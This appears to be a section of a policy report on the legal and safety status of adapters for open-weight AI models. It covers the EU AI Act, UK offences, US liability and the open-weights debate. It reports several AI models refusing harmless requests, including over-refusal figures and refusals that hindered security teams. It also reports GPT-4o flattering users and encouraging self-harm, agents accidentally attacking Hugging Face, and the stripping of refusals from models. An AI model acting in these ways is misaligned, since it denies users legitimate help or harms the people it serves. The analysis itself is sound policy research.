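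### When does a modifier become a provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

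If everyone who trained an adapter became a provider, a hobbyist could owe the same paperwork as Meta. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this. They treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, they use the computing that went into it:

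compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original training

Someone who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

A modifier who passes the threshold must document only the modification, including any data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

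The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, though a recall wouldn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

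### One million tokens against two trillion

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a user trains an adapter on one million tokens, using a 7-billion-parameter model that was originally trained on two trillion. Making a steering vector only requires running the model on example prompts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. The table assumes 200 prompts of 100 tokens each.

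| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Making a steering vector | 2 × 7 billion × 20,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training the adapter | 6 × 7 billion × 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Original training | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| One third of the original training | | 2.8 × 10²² |

The threshold is about 670,000 times the adapter's compute. The user would have to train on about 670 billion tokens, or roughly six million novels, to reach it. The estimate of the adapter's compute is slightly too high, because LoRA leaves the base weights fixed and can skip about a third of the usual calculation. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to parameter updates. Making a steering vector by averaging doesn't update any parameters, so its compute might count as zero.

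The base model in this example was trained with too little compute to meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model, which requires more than 10²³ training operations and the ability to generate language, images or video. If it had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would pass, and the threshold for modifiers would be 2.1 × 10²³ operations, five million times the adapter's compute.

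If a company personalised someone else's model for a million users, training one such adapter for each would take 4.2 × 10²² operations in total, which is above the threshold in the table. The guidelines compare a single modification with the original training and don't discuss adding up many small ones. The company could reasonably argue that each adapter creates a separate modified model, none of which comes close to the threshold.

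Someone who trains an adapter at home and keeps it there is not a provider, because they haven't placed a model on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. If a developer uploads a general-purpose model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, and hosting the file doesn't make the site one.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI keeps its customers' fine-tuned models on its own servers, so it could count as the modifier. A Tinker customer who downloads an adapter has more control and would be more likely to count as the modifier.

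### What the threshold leaves to the base model's provider

Compute is a poor guide to how much harm an add-on does. *Badllama 3* removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $2.50, using far less compute than any such threshold. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. But that would impose duties written for the largest AI companies on someone who spent a few dollars making an adapter.

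In its guidelines, the European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as small add-ons, and should include them in its risk assessment. Thinking Machines did something like this for Inkling. Its tests for dangerous knowledge included versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues found no comparable tests in the reports they read on open-weight video models.

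The AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people modify the model and share modified versions, so a provider that banned adapters would lose it. A licence limited to non-commercial or research use doesn't qualify either.

A provider can still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and objective. A ban on building biological weapons should easily meet that test. Inkling's ban on spam might not, if the use policy counts as part of the licence.

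Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that original providers will need to consider new contract terms on modifications, such as terms about performance information. An open-source provider would have to be careful with such terms, because requiring users to report every adapter might itself count as restricting modification of the model.

### The EU ban on systems for sexual fakes

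The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

A company may not put a system on the market if the system's purpose is to make this material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". For images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity made without the person's explicit consent.

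The ban probably doesn't cover an adapter alone, because it applies to "AI systems" and an adapter can't make a picture without a base model and software to run both. Someone who sells only the adapter file might therefore escape the ban, while a site that lets visitors run the adapter in the browser could violate it. AI Forensics' decoy apps received many requests to undress people, which suggests that such sites are an important target.

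The base model maker's legal responsibility depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Attaching a ready-made adapter takes a few clicks, so a regulator might well call it insignificant. Training a new adapter is more work, but Hawkins and colleagues' study suggests that it takes only a few pictures and a home computer. If neither counts as significant, companies that release image models may have to prepare for what other people's adapters do.

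The European Union's list of safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Only the first two stay with a model that someone has downloaded. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must correct the problem as far as is reasonable, given how it released the system. A company that offers the system through its own website can block the misuse, but one that released open weights is mostly limited to improving the next version.

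The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system to make this material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. So someone who makes such pictures for private purposes probably doesn't break this ban, though they may break national criminal law.

### Two UK offences that can cover the file

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". An adapter file is information in electronic form, so merely possessing one trained for this purpose would be an offence. However, the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the section as not in force in late August 2026.

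The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains the aim of the offence. Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal, but the fine-tuned models that produce them were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes such images, had found a page linking to models that depicted 128 named victims. According to the factsheet, the offence won't criminalise AI developers. The wording of the offence supports this for developers of ordinary base models, because they didn't make those models to create abuse images.

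The offence could make auditing harder, because a provider that keeps a suspicious adapter for testing would possess it. Under a power mentioned in the factsheet, ministers could let organisations hold these generators for testing, and a provider would probably need that permission before examining one.

Since 29 June 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026) has also made it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Possessing one isn't an offence under this section. A generator is covered if a reasonable person would think it was for making such images, so modest sample pictures wouldn't necessarily protect an uploader, as they could under Civitai's old rules. It is less clear whether the offence covers an adapter that depicts an actress in any setting. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported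 intimate image generators* (2026), describes the offence as covering "nudification tools".

Someone accused under section 99 can defend themselves by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. This defence will be easier for companies that run the generator, because they can check prompts, pictures and proof of consent. A person who publishes a downloadable adapter can do little once others have downloaded it.

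Under both UK offences, an internet service that stored a user's file without knowing what it was is not liable if it removes the file promptly once it knows. A site that learns from another site's list that it holds a banned adapter would therefore have a strong reason to remove it quickly.

| | EU ban | UK offence, child abuse images | UK offence, intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it cover an adapter alone? | Probably not | Yes, if made or adapted for this purpose | Yes, if a reasonable person would think it was for this use |
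| Is possession enough? | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison |
| Status | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The figure for the EU's maximum fine comes from *EU AI Act Deepfakes* (2026), an article by the face-recognition company CaraComp. All three laws are about images and similar material, and none covers an adapter that makes a language model explain how to break into a computer.

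### US law

The closest US federal rule is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to CaraComp, it requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a verified request from the victim. The Act doesn't require them to remove the adapter that made the image.

For other kinds of harm, people would mostly have to rely on state laws about negligence and defective products. Manufacturers generally aren't liable for harm caused by a substantial change made after the sale, but in some states they can be if the change was foreseeable. Thinking Machines would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee adapters for Inkling, since it released the model partly for fine-tuning. It could more plausibly argue that it couldn't foresee a particular harmful adapter.

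Under a related rule, companies that supply parts generally aren't liable if the part was sound and they had no substantial role in building it into the final product. A company that only publishes weights would fit this description better than one that helps a customer train an adapter. It is also unclear whether courts would treat freely downloadable weights as a product.

### Three parties and one injury

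Suppose one company releases an open-weight model, a developer publishes an adapter that improves its explanations of medicines, and a second company runs the two together as a public app. The app gives a customer the wrong dosage information, and the customer is hurt.

The Commission's guidelines on modifiers interpret only the AI Act and expressly exclude liability law. A developer far below the one-third threshold may therefore still have to pay compensation.

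The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more relevant. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

In this example, the customer would probably claim first against the company that runs the app. A developer who shared the adapter as a hobby would probably be exempt, but one who sold it might not be. The base model's maker could argue that its model was sound and that the adapter introduced the fault.

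Contracts among the three wouldn't settle the customer's claim. Inkling's policy makes a company responsible for its users' compliance, and Apache 2.0 disclaims liability, but the injured customer may not have agreed to either. Such terms mainly affect who ultimately pays.

The European Union requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help they will give. People who publish free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company could therefore build a high-risk service on an open-source adapter whose maker has no duty to explain it.

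If someone turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company normally has to give the new provider documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody should make that change.

Whatever the law, someone would have to show what caused the wrong answer. The app's operator could ask the same question many times with and without the adapter. If p₀ is the error rate of the base model alone and p₁ is the rate with the adapter, the share of errors due to the adapter is roughly

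(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

With invented rates of 2% without the adapter and 40% with it, the formula gives 95%, which is strong evidence against the adapter. That result doesn't show that the developer was careless, and the app's operator could still be at fault for not testing the combination. If two add-ons were harmless separately but harmful together, we couldn't use the formula to divide the blame between them.

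The operator can run this test only if it kept the exact adapter, the base model and the settings. If the customer sent a private steering vector with the request and the server didn't store it, the operator would need to get the vector from the customer.

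## Do adapters change the case for open weights?

Laws and licences mostly govern what people do with a model once they have it, but a developer must first decide whether to publish the weights at all. Adapters count against publishing because they make it easy to remove a model's safeguards, and in favour of it because many users would use them to customise an open model.

### The argument against release

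In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of such models that "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage", and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a provider can roll back a hosted model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a hosted model, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Filters that run alongside a model don't solve this problem, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

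Adapters make a modified model easier to spread. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, so a complete modified copy would take up about 640 GB at two bytes per parameter. An adapter might be a thousand times smaller. But this is mostly a gain in convenience. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed, many of them complete copies, and developers could not recall their weights even without adapters.

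Users hardly need an adapter to get past some models' safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with safeguards on. The techniques presumably didn't involve changing any weights, since the researchers could try them on a closed model.

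Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Blanco also reports an observation by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is mildly reassuring, but a month is short, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used.

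### The argument for release

Nvidia and 24 other companies published the opposing case, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), three days before Amodei's statement. They argue that open weights increase competition and let organisations avoid being locked into one provider. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

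Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Seger is also a co-author, with Casper, of the paper about managing open-weight risks, so concern about concentrated power is compatible with concern about those risks.

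Openness also helps research. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. One of its examples is the discovery of the refusal direction. That discovery also gave people an easy way to remove refusals, so it is evidence both for and against open weights.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* gives the best example of open weights helping defenders. It reports that OpenAI's AI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from the writer's own team. These cases show that a provider's safeguards can hinder defenders. A provider could fix this by loosening restrictions for verified defenders, but they would still depend on its approval.

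Amodei agrees with the letter about access, competition and customer control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more may depend on the kind of attack. A company can sometimes repair a software flaw within days of finding it, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so Amodei expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology. This is probably the most important factual disagreement between the two sides, and the evidence from GLM-5.3 concerns only software.

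Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open-weight ones, as Masnick (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models.

### The US review of 2024 and what followed

In July 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them "at this time" (NTIA, 2024). It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. The agency said that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024), and that its report offered little insight into future models.

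Two years later, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* cites July 2026 news reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The companies published their letter four days after those reports, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

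Amodei also opposes such a ban, since the people likely to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority to avoid leaving the field to China.

The government carried out some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities on 17 September 2026, but Z.ai had released the weights in August, so the assessment came too late to influence the decision to release them. A US restriction might not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights, which is why Amodei says testing would have to be global to work.

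### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines faced the same decision with Inkling, which it released in July 2026. Before release, the company tested the model on dangerous knowledge, harmful requests, and text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested it: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

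The third test is the most relevant to adapters. Thinking Machines assumed that users would remove Inkling's refusals, so it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It then ran its own tests of whether these versions could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave no extra help towards causing harm ("uplift") compared with existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of those models.

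This was more than most developers report. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. The table compares their findings with what Thinking Machines has published about Inkling.

| Safeguard | Models whose reports mention it, out of ten | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | Yes, in one sentence |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | Not mentioned |
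| Testing the model after harmful modification | 1 | Yes |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | Early access for outside testers |
| Tracing modified copies | 0 | Not mentioned |

Casper and colleagues warn that developers may use safeguards they don't report. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only model with a tampering test, and it had a separate paper on the subject.

### Does the comparison with other models hold up?

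Thinking Machines' conclusion rests on marginal risk:

added risk = risk with the new model available − risk with only the existing models

If a criminal can already download a more capable model, withholding a weaker one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of it. That reasoning is plausible for Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. The gap makes it less likely that Inkling had unusual hacking abilities, although the benchmark doesn't test hacking.

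The company's evidence is hard to check, though. Its account gives no scores for the modified versions and doesn't say how much training they received or which open models it compared them with. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than those of other US companies. If the training was brief or poorly done, someone else might bring out more of the model's abilities, and Casper and colleagues say that results from such tests depend heavily on how testers try to do this.

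Training a model to comply also covers only part of what an adapter can do, because a larger adapter might teach the model new material. To estimate the worst case, the company would need to train versions on specialist weapons or hacking data, which it doesn't report doing. The same training might improve rival models just as much, in which case its comparison with them would still hold.

The comparison can also miss changes in who can run a model. Even when compressed, Inkling needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory, while Inkling-Small needs 180 GB. Yet Inkling-Small scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs (80.2% against 77.6%), according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). If the same holds for harmful tasks, a smaller model could add risk without being more capable than existing ones. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility.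 DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size, had a similar overall score, which supports the company's conclusion in this case.

A more basic problem is that the standard moves. Suppose that tests can't detect a difference of less than 5% in how dangerous two models are, and that each new release is 5% more dangerous than the last. After 15 releases, the danger would be

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

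times its original level, although every developer could say that its own model added no material risk. Developers can also make bigger jumps. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking abilities would have failed this comparison in July, but a similar model could pass it in September, because GLM-5.3 was then available to everyone. The least cautious developer ends up setting the standard for the rest.

That standard is rising quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models matched the hacking test results of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

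A fixed limit on dangerous abilities wouldn't drift like this. But if one developer ignored the limit, the others would be withholding models no more dangerous than one anybody could download. A fixed limit therefore works best when nearly every capable developer follows it; otherwise, comparison with existing models makes more sense. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

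### Opening a model in stages

A developer can also give people more access gradually. Thinking Machines describes a path that starts with letting selected users get answers from a model, then extends this access to the public, and may end with open weights. Hosted fine-tuning, such as the company's Tinker service, comes just before open weights.

| Stage | What users can do | What the provider can still do |
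|---|---|---|
| Answers only, for selected users | Send prompts | Monitor use, filter answers, close accounts |
| Answers only, for the public | Send prompts | The same, for many more people |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train adapters on their own data | The same, and inspect training data and delete stored adapters |
| Open weights | Change anything and run it anywhere | Nothing about copies that people have already downloaded |

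The company says that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It is right that customers can customise the model, but they still depend on the provider. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose their customised models when OpenAI shuts down the base models.

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, people can run every adapter they have saved for it without using the provider's machines, including adapters the provider has since banned. A provider that plans to open a model later should therefore think carefully about letting people download adapters for it.

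Staged access can give defenders a head start. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, these researchers were writing about an openly available one with similar abilities. A developer can choose how long to hold back its own model, but defenders lose their head start when a rival releases an equivalent.

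Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but organisations often take longer to install updates.

Inkling's release mostly skipped the stages. The weights appeared on Hugging Face as the model went live on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. This fits the company's rule of choosing the most open option that the evidence supports, since it had judged the added risk to be small. But the release therefore provides little evidence about how well staged access works. The company also hasn't decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or keep it from advancing.

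Evidence from the early stages may be too reassuring, because people who know a provider is watching have a reason to behave. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial will usually not want to restrict the training data, so that it can see realistic misuse. They reason that users would then have little reason to hide what they are doing. I doubt this would hold for serious criminals, who could still fear being reported. Their suggestion also conflicts with Thinking Machines' promise to maintain guardrails during this stage, since a provider that blocks harmful training learns less about what people would do without the block.

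Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping a few layers of a model on the provider's machines and releasing the rest. So far, attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, though nobody knows how much harder this becomes with larger models. Encrypted models are another possibility, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

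### Who should decide how a model behaves?

Better tests could settle some of these disagreements, but not whose values a model should follow. Thinking Machines argues that "the knowledge of what AI should do lives with the people doing the work". It says that all models contain their makers' assumptions, and that open weights let other people inspect and change those assumptions.

This is a good argument against having a few companies choose one personality and one set of rules for everybody. But the people who control a model often aren't the people it affects. When Nvidia and the other signatories write about greater control, they mostly mean control by organisations. An employer could use that control to give staff a model that discourages complaints, and the staff might have no say.

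Pluralistic alignment aims to serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes several goals, including models that users can steer towards a particular perspective and models that present a range of reasonable answers. A personal steering vector serves the first goal, but can work against the second if it makes the model agree with its owner about everything. *Personalisation within Bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, 2023) lists polarisation among the risks of personalised models.

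Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of rules. Laws set limits for everyone, providers can add restrictions, and users make their own choices within both. A hosted model can work this way because the provider can enforce its restrictions on every request. With open weights, the provider can do little to enforce them. Much of the argument over open weights is therefore about whether the provider's restrictions should be binding.

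People have good reasons to want a way around a provider's control. Providers are unelected, and their rules can be too strict. Thinking Machines Lab reports that on the harmless requests in FORTRESS, a safety test, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.1% and Inkling 95.9%, which suggests that Claude refused many requests it should have answered. Claude did better on the harmful requests, scoring 96.0% to Inkling's 78.0%. Thinking Machines competes with Anthropic and ran the comparison itself, but Claude's low score on harmless requests matches the complaints from security teams. A government might also require a provider to censor political subjects, and an adapter could remove that censorship from an open model.

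However, the same adapter might remove refusals about weapons, and the people harmed by a weapon did not choose the user's values. This suggests a rough division. Users should decide matters that mainly affect themselves, such as tone, humour, political perspective and how blunt the advice is. Limits that protect other people, such as those on weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of real people, should apply to every user.

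The division gets harder when the same answer can protect one person and harm another. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same scan of the same program, and the difference is whether the program's owner agreed to it. A hosted provider can ask for proof of that agreement, but an open-weight model can't check it reliably. A developer that releases one must either let it answer both people or train it to refuse both, knowing that the criminal may use an adapter to undo the refusal.
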